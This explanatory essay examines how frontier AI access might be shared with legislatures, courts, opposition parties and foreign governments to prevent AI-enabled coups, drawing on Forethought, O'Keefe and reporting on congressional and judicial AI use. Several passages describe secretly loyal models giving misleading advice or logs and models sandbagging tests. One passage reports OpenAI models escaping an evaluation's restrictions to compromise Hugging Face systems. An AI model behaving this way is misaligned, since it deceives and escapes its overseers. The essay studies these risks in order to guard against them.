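# Sharing Advanced AI Among States and Branches of Government to Prevent Concentration of Control

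## What can be shared, with whom, and what danger it is meant to reduce

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026, five American companies build nearly all of the leading models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. A small number of people decide who else may use the newest ones. Anthropic first opened Mythos, a model with unusual skill in cybersecurity, to a few partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar group called Daybreak. In July 2026, CNBC cited two unnamed people in reporting that the White House had begun to choose which companies get access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official responded that it does not approve releases.

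Outsiders also see only part of what exists. In November 2026, Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relayed an Axios report that some models inside the leading companies are far more capable than any the public can use. This account is second-hand, and the problem is that nobody outside the companies can check it.

Exclusive access means that one actor can use a powerful AI capability and no independent actor can. If it lasts, the result may be concentration of control, in which one person, small group or country commands advanced AI that nobody else can match or check. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how a small group with such access could seize a state, even an established democracy, though only with AI well beyond what existed in April 2025. *A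 Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem between countries, which it calls a choice between dependency and weakness. A state that buys its AI abroad depends on a seller who can copy its data or cut it off, but a state that refuses to buy falls behind.

If a company chief or a president would otherwise be the only one with an AI capability, one proposed remedy is to share it with legislatures, courts, auditors and opposition parties at home, and with other governments abroad. But "sharing" can mean anything from a briefing to a seat on the board, and people who argue about it often mean different things.

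### Five things that "sharing" can mean

The least a developer can share is information about capabilities: what a model can do in tests, what rules it is supposed to follow, and how the company uses its computing power. Forethought lists this separately from sharing the capabilities themselves. A parliamentary committee with a good report can ask better questions, write a law, or warn hospitals to patch their software, but it cannot run the model to check whether the report is accurate. The developer can't take back what the committee has read, but it can stop sending reports, and each report is out of date as soon as the next model arrives.

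Monitored access lets people use a model that runs on the operator's machines. Users receive only the model's answers, and the operator logs their requests and can cut them off. This access is enough for most purposes. An auditor can test the developer's claims, and a legislator's staff can have the model search a thousand-page budget. Monitored access is also the easiest form of sharing on the list to withdraw. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the supplier can degrade the service or withhold the best capabilities without cutting anyone off. The operator can also see users' questions, which is awkward for an opposition party investigating a government that the operator depends on for contracts.

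Anyone who holds a usable copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer. As Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* explains, the holder can put the model on its own machines and modify it for special tasks. The holder can also remove the guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. Once the copy has left, the developer has no dependable way to get it back. A licence may still forbid some uses (Meta's licence for its Llama models rules out most military ones), but a court has to enforce it, and courts rarely succeed against a foreign defence ministry. The copy does not give the holder access to the next model, and it needs a data centre to run on if many people are to use it.

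The means to train a model can also be shared. These are compute, which is the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models, and the know-how to use it. A recipient with both can train a new model when the old one becomes outdated, and can set its own rules for it. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the hardware for it will cost $20.6 billion by then. The giver can take back some of what it shares. The recipient keeps the know-how and any chips already delivered, but those chips wear out, and the owner of rented chips can end the lease. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a Reuters report that Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has allegedly delayed its releases because it lost access to advanced chips after Washington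 tightened its rules on renting computing capacity to Chinese firms.

The strongest form of sharing, at least on paper, is a vote over development. Before a model exists, a recipient with a vote can help decide whether to train it, which tests it must pass, and who may use it afterwards. The clearest example is a joint project, an AI developer that several states own and govern together. The giver can take a vote back only by breaking an agreement. Doing so would hurt its public standing, but the country that hosts the data centre is physically able to do it. The ranking is therefore rough, because in a crisis a country with only a board seat could end up with less than a country with only a copy of the weights.

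Information and monitored access are the safest things to share because the giver can stop providing them at any time, but this also makes them weak checks on a giver that turns bad. A recipient of model weights can keep using them if the giver's intentions change, but also if its own do. How much this matters depends on the recipient. A court hearing one case about a government's use of AI may need only test results and a few weeks of access, while a state that fears being cut off in wartime needs something nobody can switch off from abroad.

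### Inside a state and between states

Advanced AI can be shared with the domestic institutions that are supposed to watch the executive and the AI companies, such as the legislature, courts, auditors and opposition parties, or with other governments, whether allies or rivals. Proposals often treat these as one cause because both spread power, but success in one does not advance the other. For example, giving the US Congress full access would not reassure a South Korean government worried about losing its AI service.

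Balancing power between states can conflict with balancing it between branches of government. Suppose the United States lets an ally's interior ministry use a frontier model for planning, drafting and sifting intelligence. This narrows the gap between the two countries but widens the gap inside the ally, because the minister now has a tool that parliament, which oversees him, lacks. The ally's democracy may be worse off unless parliament's access is a condition of the deal. But sharing with more branches also makes foreign spying easier, since every extra committee with a login or a copy is another target.

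### How concentrated frontier AI is

The newest count of compute by country, dated 27 October 2026, is in *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where the world's AI chips have gone since 2022. About 72% of their computing power ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that draws on the same data, the American share was 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

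The Chinese figure is the less certain of the two. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100 equivalents" into China through 2025, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. At the middle of that range, smuggled hardware would make up roughly a third of China's compute. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage at roughly 16 to 1, more than double what Epoch's shares imply, though the two may be counting different things.

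Proposals from 2025 often use an older split. Abecassis and colleagues give the United States 75%, China 15% and the European Union 5%, and the first two shares match Epoch AI's count of large chip clusters for May 2025. In their world chart for October 2025, the whole United States has 1,079,000 H100 equivalents, but Epoch now estimates that OpenAI alone was using more than that two months later. The older data evidently missed a lot of hardware, so the customs-based shares are the better guide.

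Who owns the machines matters as well as where they are. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a single company outside the United States, Taiwan's TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

How many frontier developers there are depends on how strictly one counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five, which Epoch describes as five of the top developers and not as a full list. These are its estimates of the compute each was using in December 2025:

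| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

All five belong to American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A looser count would include Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. But Tom's Hardware reported that in November 2026 the best public model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests, was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

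Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, roughly limit how long access to advanced AI can stay exclusive. Epoch AI reported in May that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. They trail by more in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months on 16 October 2026. Earlier in the year, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months. The lag may now be growing again. Tom's Hardware reports a forecast of up to nine months, because Chinese developers are short of chips and American developers have made their models harder to copy.

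These lags are measured from models that outside testers could access. If Axios is right about what the companies keep in-house, the insiders' head start is longer. Even a few months could matter, because Forethought warns that once AI systems outdo human experts at AI research, the leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals.

### Three costs, and who wants what

Every form of sharing has a price, and most of the disagreement is about three costs.

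One risk of sharing advanced AI is theft or misuse. Each new recipient adds a chance of proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who would misuse it or fail to guard it. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model produced working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

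Another danger is racing, in which developers or states cut safety effort to be first. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". On that view, sharing that shortens the lead also leaves less time for safety work. Others reply that a rival who expects a share has less reason to race.

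The last drawback is slower decisions. Tom's Hardware reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In such a case, somebody has to be able to shut a model down without first convening several governments. Votes over development cause most of this delay, while a committee that only reads test results doesn't add much.

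The main positions are these, and a person can hold more than one of them:

- Forethought wants developers to share capabilities with several independent parties, so that no company chief or head of state has them alone.
- Some would have the leading state, at present the United States, give other governments dependable access to its models, so that they need not fear being shut out.
- Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers, which have real AI resources but no frontier developer of their own, to pool them and build a frontier model together.
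- Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, defends open release on the ground that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.
- Advocates of restriction would keep the most dangerous capabilities in a few well-guarded hands, and one of them, Papadatos, told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

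## The case for sharing among branches of government and political parties

Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and a workforce, and because these people can refuse orders, some power stays spread through society. Forethought's coup report, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, builds on this fact. Forethought's 2026 follow-up, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, cites South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, when several commanders refused orders and probably prevented something much worse.

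*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026), written for the Institute for Law and AI, makes a legal version of the argument. American soldiers and civil servants have their own duty to obey the law and lack many of the president's legal protections, so they have good reason to refuse illegal orders. An AI system can't go to prison and has no reputation to lose. Unless the law requires otherwise, a government could have it built to obey every order.

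A leader with capable enough AI could therefore replace the people who might have refused. A general strike would also lose most of its force if machines could do the strikers' jobs. Forethought has in mind AI that outperforms top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and in some scenarios robots that can replace soldiers. Using a chatbot to draft a ministry's memos doesn't give a leader this power, because the ministry still has staff who can refuse.

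### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and his co-authors name three risk factors. One is singular loyalty, in which AI systems openly obey one person or a small group. Forethought imagines an army that buys AI-controlled robots in a hurry because war seems close. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The head of state can openly push for the robots' loyalty because he is the commander-in-chief. In a 2025 AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson argued that the US Constitution was clearly designed to limit the president's control over the military, but he could not be confident that its text rules out a loyal robot army.

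A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while it works for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. Once AI systems build their successors, one generation could pass the loyalty to the next, and a government might buy the result without knowing. Davidson thought in August 2025 that a company would find this very hard to get away with, because models were still erratic. Someone might also find the loyalty years later by running a better test on stored weights, which is a reason for someone outside the company to make sure the weights survive.

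Exclusive access can arise when one project pulls far ahead of the others, or when a few people inside the leading project shut out their colleagues. A chief executive could demand an unmonitored version of the model, arguing that monitoring slows him down. Once AI does the research, few human researchers need access. The remaining insiders could hide how capable their system is by having it do badly on tests.

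Exclusive access makes both kinds of loyalty easier to arrange. A head of state with the best AI adviser in the country could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army over parliament's objections. The head of a company whose AI is the best at AI research could use it to build in a loyalty that nobody else's tools can find. Secret loyalty can also create exclusive access, because a secretly loyal model could do its best work for its master and give everyone else weak or misleading advice. A parliament using such a model would wrongly believe it had the same help as the minister the model served.

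For these reasons, Forethought considers a single centralised project especially dangerous. Some Americans, including a congressional commission, have called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. If the US government merged the leading developers into one, no outsider would know enough about the newest techniques to audit the project, and its own auditors would have to rely on AI systems that might share the hidden loyalty they were looking for. When several developers are at a similar level, one company's systems can monitor another's. A project without competitors would also have less reason to share its best models, since it would have no market share to lose. The whole government would depend on one supplier, so a single flaw could affect every branch at once.

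Forethought accepts that centralisation could reduce racing, allow more safety work and make theft harder. If it happens anyway, Forethought wants legislative committees and courts to oversee the project and several organisations to have licences to sell the project's models. It also suggests that the legislature could approve appointments to the project's top posts. Forethought's 2026 policy paper calls for somebody to draft such a plan now, because governments in a crisis tend to use whatever template already exists.

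### Who should hold a dangerous capability

Spreading a dangerous capability can make a coup harder but proliferation more likely. Forethought compares the two risks in a matrix with four cases: nobody has the capability, one actor has it, several trusted actors have it, or the public has it. Cyber capability, the skill of finding and exploiting software flaws, is a useful example of all four cases.

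If every model refuses to help with hacking, nobody has the capability and there is little to abuse. But the models must refuse everyone, including the developer's own executives. If one executive can get around the refusals, that person alone has the capability, which is the worst case. Defenders also lose a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. The arrangement is unlikely to last, since open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones within months.

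Suppose instead that only the president's office has the capability. Proliferation risk is fairly low, because only one place needs guarding, but Forethought rates the coup risk as very high. The office could break into the systems of parliament, the opposition or the army, and nobody else would have an equally good tool to find the weak points first.

Several trusted actors might share access, such as the security teams of parliament, the army and the AI companies, along with independent auditors. Each can look for flaws in its own systems and notice odd behaviour by the others, but each is also another place from which the capability can leak. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is close to this arrangement. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Mythos lowers the number of people a plotter would need to cause targeted disruption.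 The post considers Glasswing a useful precedent because it let critical organisations strengthen their defences first, but adds that it also concentrates decision-making. Anthropic chose the partners without a vote by any legislature.

If the public has a cyber capability, no president has an edge from it, but criminals get it on the same day as hospitals. This is less dangerous once the hospitals have patched their software. Part of Forethought's advice on cyber is therefore to give defenders access first and widen it later.

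The third case only helps if the trusted actors are independent of each other. Five agencies that all answer to the president count as one actor for this purpose, and five committees that all use accounts at one company are not much more independent if the concern is the company's chief. Forethought lists AI safety institutes, which are often government bodies, among the trusted recipients. O'Keefe argues that Congress should not depend on the American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, because it belongs to the executive branch.

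### Different advice for different capabilities

Forethought doesn't recommend giving everything to everyone who might act as a check. Its advice depends on the capability:

| Capability | Who should receive it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Military | No wide sharing; several government bodies, executive and legislative, oversee development and use | Weapons skills are dangerous in many hands, but one unsupervised holder could stage a coup |
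| Cyber | First those who secure critical systems, especially in AI projects and the military; others later | Defenders need time to fix flaws |
| AI research | The developer's employees and auditors | Outsiders with weaker tools could miss a secret loyalty |
| Strategy | The public where this is safe; otherwise a developer's employees and board, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | Broad access is useful, and it stops one side from outplaying the rest |

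One proposal is to involve enough people in weapons research that somebody would raise the alarm before a coup. The military would also buy AI from several independent developers and split command so that no single person directs enough machines to seize power.

Cyber defenders also need oversight, because someone who finds a flaw could exploit it instead of fixing it. Forethought suggests that several people oversee this work, so that no one person is alone in knowing about an important flaw. The first defenders inside an AI company should not include its executives or the staff who run the final stage of training, since they are best placed to insert a secret loyalty into a model.

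For AI research, an auditor needs much more than the ability to use a model. Forethought asks developers to give access to model internals, training data and, ideally, the training code with its full history of changes. A loyalty that hardly shows in a model's answers may be much easier to find in the training code that produced it.

Opposition parties and foreign governments each appear in only one row of the table. Under this scheme, an opposition leader would get help with planning, analysis and law, but not hacking tools or weapons designs. Forethought would also give legislators from all major parties information about the other three capabilities. Sharing among parties is therefore a more modest proposal than it sounds. It is also harder to carry out than the table suggests, because a single general-purpose model may have all four capabilities. A developer would need filters that reliably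 give each user some of a model's skills and withhold the rest.

### Seeing what the executive does with its own AI

Suppose a defence committee has the same model as the defence ministry. The committee can ask what a ministry could do with the model, but it still doesn't know what the ministry has done with it. The supplier may not know either. According to Forethought's policy paper, government contracts often require AI companies to retain no data, and much of the work is secret.

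Under the policy paper's remedy, Congress would require the executive to keep full logs of government AI use and would class them as federal records. Software would flag suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, ideally a congressional committee or a court like the one that approves intelligence surveillance. National security whistleblowers would get the right to talk to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would get the capacity to examine AI used in national security.

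No committee could read such logs by hand, so Forethought wants people to develop audit technology, in which AI systems check other AI systems' records and flag what looks wrong. Early versions exist for companies that use a lot of AI labour, but somebody would have to adapt them for classified work. Forethought is hopeful about this because AI systems write out their thinking and leave records, which human officials mostly don't. That helps if the systems are honest, but a secretly loyal system might well write a misleading log. I therefore expect the logs to catch a leader who misuses ordinary AI more reliably than one whose AI helps him hide.

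If a legislature could have only the records or the model, the records would probably be more useful. Its staff could search them with last year's AI, but they couldn't use even the best model to examine an order the legislature had never received. The records may also be relatively easy to get. Congress passes fewer and fewer bills, but it has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year. Forethought notes that members can attach AI rules to these bills more easily than they can pass a separate law.

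### Keeping up with a faster executive

Hadshar has since given a reason for sharing that doesn't depend on anyone planning a coup. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, she said elections could continue while a small group with much better AI made the important decisions. Checks and balances developed over centuries among people who worked at human speed. An executive with a vast AI workforce could finish a project before a court began hearing a challenge to it.

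She would therefore like the legislature, the judiciary and investigative journalists to have frontier AI, not only the executive. She groups this with public fact-checking and forecasting tools as measures that help people understand what is going on, and prefers such measures because they are useful in many scenarios. Audits for secret loyalties are useful in fewer scenarios, and she warns that measures like these could backfire by shifting the chance of a power grab from one actor to another.

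But a judge who relies on AI to sort evidence also relies on whoever built it. Hadshar expects people to need AI filters just to follow events, and she worries that the filters may be biased. A legislature that gets all its AI from the president's favourite supplier may be worse off than one that works more slowly without AI, which is another argument for having several suppliers.

Access is also of little use without compute. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions of copies of a human-level system, and perhaps billions. If an executive ran a million copies and a legislature ran a thousand of the same model, the executive could put a thousand times as much work into a budget dispute. The legislature wouldn't need as many copies as the executive, since checking a plan usually takes less work than making one, but it would need more than a few hundred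 logins. Hadshar wants compute to be more widely accessible for much the same reason.

Legislators and judges also have to be able to use the tools. Forethought proposes training them, building software for their work, and creating fellowships that bring in technical experts. It also proposes bringing back the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on new technology. Even with all of this, Congress might still be able to see a problem but have no obvious point at which to stop it.

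O'Keefe concludes that Congress must change how it checks the executive and approve the riskiest AI systems before the executive uses them. The Senate confirms department heads but not every clerk, which makes sense when a clerk can do only limited damage. But if one AI system does nearly all the work of a department, its design matters at least as much as the choice of department head.

Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", perhaps including criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. Using AI in these areas would be illegal unless a statute allowed it. Congress would approve some things in advance, such as testing and many narrow systems. For anything else, the president would submit a proposal describing the model, its safeguards, its test results, who may operate it and for what purpose. The two branches would negotiate before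 Congress voted on an ordinary bill. The bill could set an expiry date, require regular reports, or void the approval if the executive broke its terms. Officials who wilfully ignored the ban, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

This gives Congress a vote on deploying AI more than it gives Congress AI to use. O'Keefe grants that congressional gridlock is a reasonable objection. The executive can now go ahead when Congress does nothing, but under a default ban it would have to wait, which would give the president a reason to answer questions. Useful systems could then be delayed for years, or impatient officials could relabel them as "testing".

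### Partisan recipients and determined leaders

Legislators might use their access to advanced AI for partisan gain. A committee member might leak what they learn from a model, or use it to dig through an opponent's past. A majority leader with frontier AI could also gain the kind of concentrated control that sharing is meant to prevent.

Forethought answers this mainly by sharing with several parties at once and having more than one of them monitor any dangerous use. O'Keefe has a more detailed plan for staff, proposing a Congressional AI Research Office with separate majority and minority teams and a small shared group for less political work. The majority would get more money, but the minority would have protected funding, so both sides would have experts they trust. Staff with security clearances could examine secret systems on secure computers, and members of Congress could try prototypes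 there.

The office would guard against abuse better than against leaks. Rival teams can check each other's claims about a surveillance system, but each added team means more people who know how the system works and could leak it. The two-team design fits the American system well. In a parliament where the government controls the majority, the governing party could cut the minority team's funding when that team asked awkward questions, so the funding would need stronger protection.

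A determined leader might also take the access away. Forethought admits that someone on the way to seizing power could remove many of its safeguards, but argues for building them anyway. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing information or a vote. Safeguards that cost little are harder to attack as wasteful. Forethought also thinks many leaders are opportunists, who would take power if it came easily but would not work through a dozen obstacles to get it. And since nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have an interest in rules that bind whoever it is.

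A dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic has since tested the point about suppliers. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, in a dispute that O'Keefe connects to questions such as whether the military may use language models in lethal autonomous weapons. In March 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction. So a government that can't rewrite a company's terms can still penalize the company for them, and it took a court to stop that, at least temporarily. The judge didn't need a frontier model to intervene, which suggests that independence and legal authority matter more than software.

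The opportunist argument is the most convincing because it only requires sharing to remove easy chances to take control. Sharing does little against a leader who already controls the courts and the majority party. Forethought says that its analysis of safeguards is specific to democracies. Countries such as China and Russia may have no independent branch left to share with. Davidson told AXRP that these countries seem at very large risk of their leaders using AI to cement control, and that the situation sometimes feels a bit hopeless to him.

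### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The main alternative to sharing is to leave control of the AI where it is and change how the AI behaves. O'Keefe has argued in earlier work for law-following AI, which would require government AI systems to obey the law and refuse illegal instructions from anyone. This would restore something like the check that soldiers provide when they refuse illegal orders. Forethought also recommends law-following AI, along with rules against helping anyone insert a secret loyalty into an AI system.

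Sharing AI is weakest as a safeguard when a president can use military robots to seize power. Asked on the AXRP podcast why other people couldn't use their own AI to stop a president, Davidson said that the government controls the military's machines. Parliament's AI could analyse the situation and make recommendations, but it would have no authority over the robots, and nobody could install it on them. He also thinks that openly loyal military AI could be enough for a coup by itself, but finds it much less clear that exclusive access to AI could be. A parliament with excellent AI might therefore understand a coup and still be unable to prevent it, while robots that refused the order could prevent it even if parliament knew nothing.

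Law-following AI is also an incomplete safeguard, since many steps towards unchecked power are legal. O'Keefe describes a system that combines data from many agencies, finds thousands of real crimes and recommends whom to prosecute. A government could use it only against its opponents. Each case might be sound individually, and defendants can rarely prove that prosecutors targeted them selectively. An AI that follows the law could carry out every step. An opposition party with access to the system's logs and a good model of its own could notice the pattern and publish it.

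Somebody must also decide what the law requires when lawyers disagree. Forethought considers three answers and finds a problem with each. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, the writers get too much power. If it defers completely to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading, a clever leader may find a loophole or persuade the AI to accept one. Forethought recommends that many independent groups make a very large effort to test systems on difficult cases before anyone deploys them.

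The two remedies also work at different times. Davidson thinks the most obvious way to use exclusive access is to get loyal systems adopted, through better political strategy and technical advice. Sharing matters most at this stage, while people are still arguing about what the army should buy and whom its machines should obey. Law-following AI matters later, when somebody gives an illegal order. It also depends on the earlier stage, because a secretly loyal system would appear to follow the law until its master called on it. Outsiders have to inspect the training before they can trust a system to refuse such orders, which requires the deep access that Forethought wants auditors to have.

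## What access legislatures and courts have in practice

In August 2025 Anthropic offered its model Claude to all three branches of the US government for one dollar, while OpenAI's one-dollar offer covered only the executive. As written, Anthropic's offer came close to what Forethought recommends, because a Senate aide, a judge's clerk and a Treasury official could all have used the same model on the same terms.

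The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, negotiated the agreement. Each participating agency could use Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government for up to a year. According to Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* (2025), the government version met the strictest security standard for sensitive but unclassified work, and users would get new models as they came out. Executive agencies could buy Claude from GSA's existing catalogue, but Congress and the courts had to approve it themselves and then use their own contracts. The extra step makes sense, since it would be odd for the president's purchasing office to choose the software that judges use, but it also gave the executive branch a head start.

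It is unclear how widely Congress used the $1 price. House Speaker Mike Johnson's office said in September 2025 that such offers applied to Congress, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). But when the Senate approved three chatbots the following March, FedScoop could not establish whether the Senate had received the discounts (*ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*). POPVOX, a company that analyses congressional records, counted $13,396 in House payments for Claude between January 2025 and March 2026. Some of these payments may predate the deal, but they suggest that a number of offices bought ordinary subscriptions.

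### Chatbots in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives chose Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, for its main rollout. Technical staff began testing it in June 2025, and a speaker at a House hearing later reported that 150 member offices had licences. Every office could sign up from January 2026. By August, staff were using about half of the 6,000 licences, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The House had also released a secure premium chatbot to all staff in June, according to the House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026).

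Many offices also buy their own tools. The Next Web reports a CNBC analysis that found ChatGPT in at least 71 member offices, roughly one in six. POPVOX could identify only $156,693 of House spending on AI tools over fifteen months. Committees, where most oversight happens, spent $33,902 of that. These figures exclude Copilot, which the House buys centrally.

Staff use chatbots to summarise bills, sort constituents' letters, and draft speeches and amendments. House guidance forbids them to enter constituents' personal information into a chatbot, or to use one to make deepfakes, decide personnel matters or finalise legislation. Most of the staff the Post interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name anyone either chamber had formally disciplined for breaking them.

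Some of the work helps with oversight. One House subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. A person familiar with House operations told the Post that Congress can't oversee the executive effectively unless it keeps pace with how the executive works. Hadshar makes a similar argument for giving legislatures frontier AI.

Copilot is less useful to an opposition party because it will not criticise parties or politicians. A minority aide can use it to summarise a budget but not to write a statement attacking the president over that budget. Presumably the House wanted to keep a publicly funded tool out of campaigning. The aide can switch to ChatGPT, but someone else has still decided which parts of the aide's job Copilot can help with.

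The Senate approved three chatbots for official use in a March 2026 memo, published in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*. Every Senate employee can use Copilot Chat and can have one free licence for either ChatGPT Enterprise or Google's Gemini. According to the memo, Copilot can help with "routine Senate work", such as editing documents, preparing briefings and doing research. The memo goes further than approvals from 2023, which FedScoop reports allowed only evaluation or work with non-sensitive data. Neither chamber publishes its AI policy or its list of approved tools. The aides who oversee the intelligence agencies handle classified information, and the memo does not specify what they may do with the chatbots, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*.

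Aubrey Wilson, a former House staffer, told a House subcommittee that it is not uncommon for the House to take more than a year to review a new AI tool, and that some requests never get a formal answer (Wilson 2026, *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Wilson works for the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI, and she was asking for money for such training, so she had a reason to stress the problem. But if she is right about the delays, open-weight developers could match the model inside a tool before the House approves it.

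The agencies that do research for Congress are not far ahead of it in using AI. Wilson says that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) has tested AI on bill summaries for years and still has thousands of bills left to summarise. The acting Librarian of Congress, who oversees CRS, asked for $5.4 million for an AI platform but said that CRS could not accept a single invented fact or bad citation. No current model meets that standard, so Congress could pay for the platform and then not use it. Forethought would like the Government Accountability Office to examine AI in national security. That office already has an innovation lab, so Wilson left it out of her funding request.

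Chatbots also do much less than AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person prompting each one. No parliamentary institution in any country has formally approved agents for internal use, according to the newsletter Keeping Pace. The House has started to experiment. In July 2026 it opened a secure environment in which staff can build their own tools, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Subcommittee on Modernization & Innovation Announces Launch of House AI Innovators Pipeline* (2026). So far staff have worked on tools for managing schedules, summarising bills and following floor debates. These are useful, but far from the large AI workforce that Forethought thinks an executive might one day have.

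### Research tools in the courts

Federal judges have been more cautious. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their work. But LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 5.4% used one daily and 17% weekly, about 25 judges in total. Even these figures may overstate use across the judiciary, since judges interested in AI were probably more likely to answer.

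The AI tools judges use are mostly legal research software. The most popular were the AI features of Westlaw, a legal database, which 38.4% of respondents had used. Judges are also trying general chatbots. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes judges exploring AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. One magistrate judge in Florida used AI during a hearing to research a point that had just come up.

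Federal judges largely set their own rules for how their staff use AI. About a third of the federal judges surveyed permit or encourage AI in their chambers, 20% prohibit it and nearly 18% discourage it, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. The judiciary's interim guidance allows AI but is voluntary. In MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, Judge Xavier Rodriguez, who co-wrote the survey, says that the 94 federal districts have in effect 94 separate IT departments and no common standards.

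Courts have good reasons to be cautious about using AI. MeriTalk's *Federal Courts Launch AI Task Force to Draft New Guidance* describes complaints about orders that two federal judges issued with the help of generative AI. The orders allegedly named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. A court that makes such mistakes loses some of the authority that lets it check a president.

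Better research software would help a judge read a long case file faster. But to find out how a government's AI system chose suspects, the judge would still have to order the government to hand over its records or let an expert examine the system.

### Who sees a new model first

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which arranges for the government to see some new models before almost anyone else. Officials must develop a classified set of tests of a model's skill at hacking and other cyber work. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

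A developer can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The public may have to wait longer than these partners. The government must protect the developer's secrets and accept limits on use and disclosure. Under the order, none of this may be read as a compulsory licence for new models.

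Every office involved in the process is in the executive branch. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security lead it, acting partly through the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, and they consult the White House and the Commerce Department. The order gives no role to any legislator, court or congressional agency. A separate clause on cyber defence would help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, but it does not mention Congress or the courts. The government and a developer could still choose the House's security team as a trusted partner under the order, but the House has no right to ask for this.

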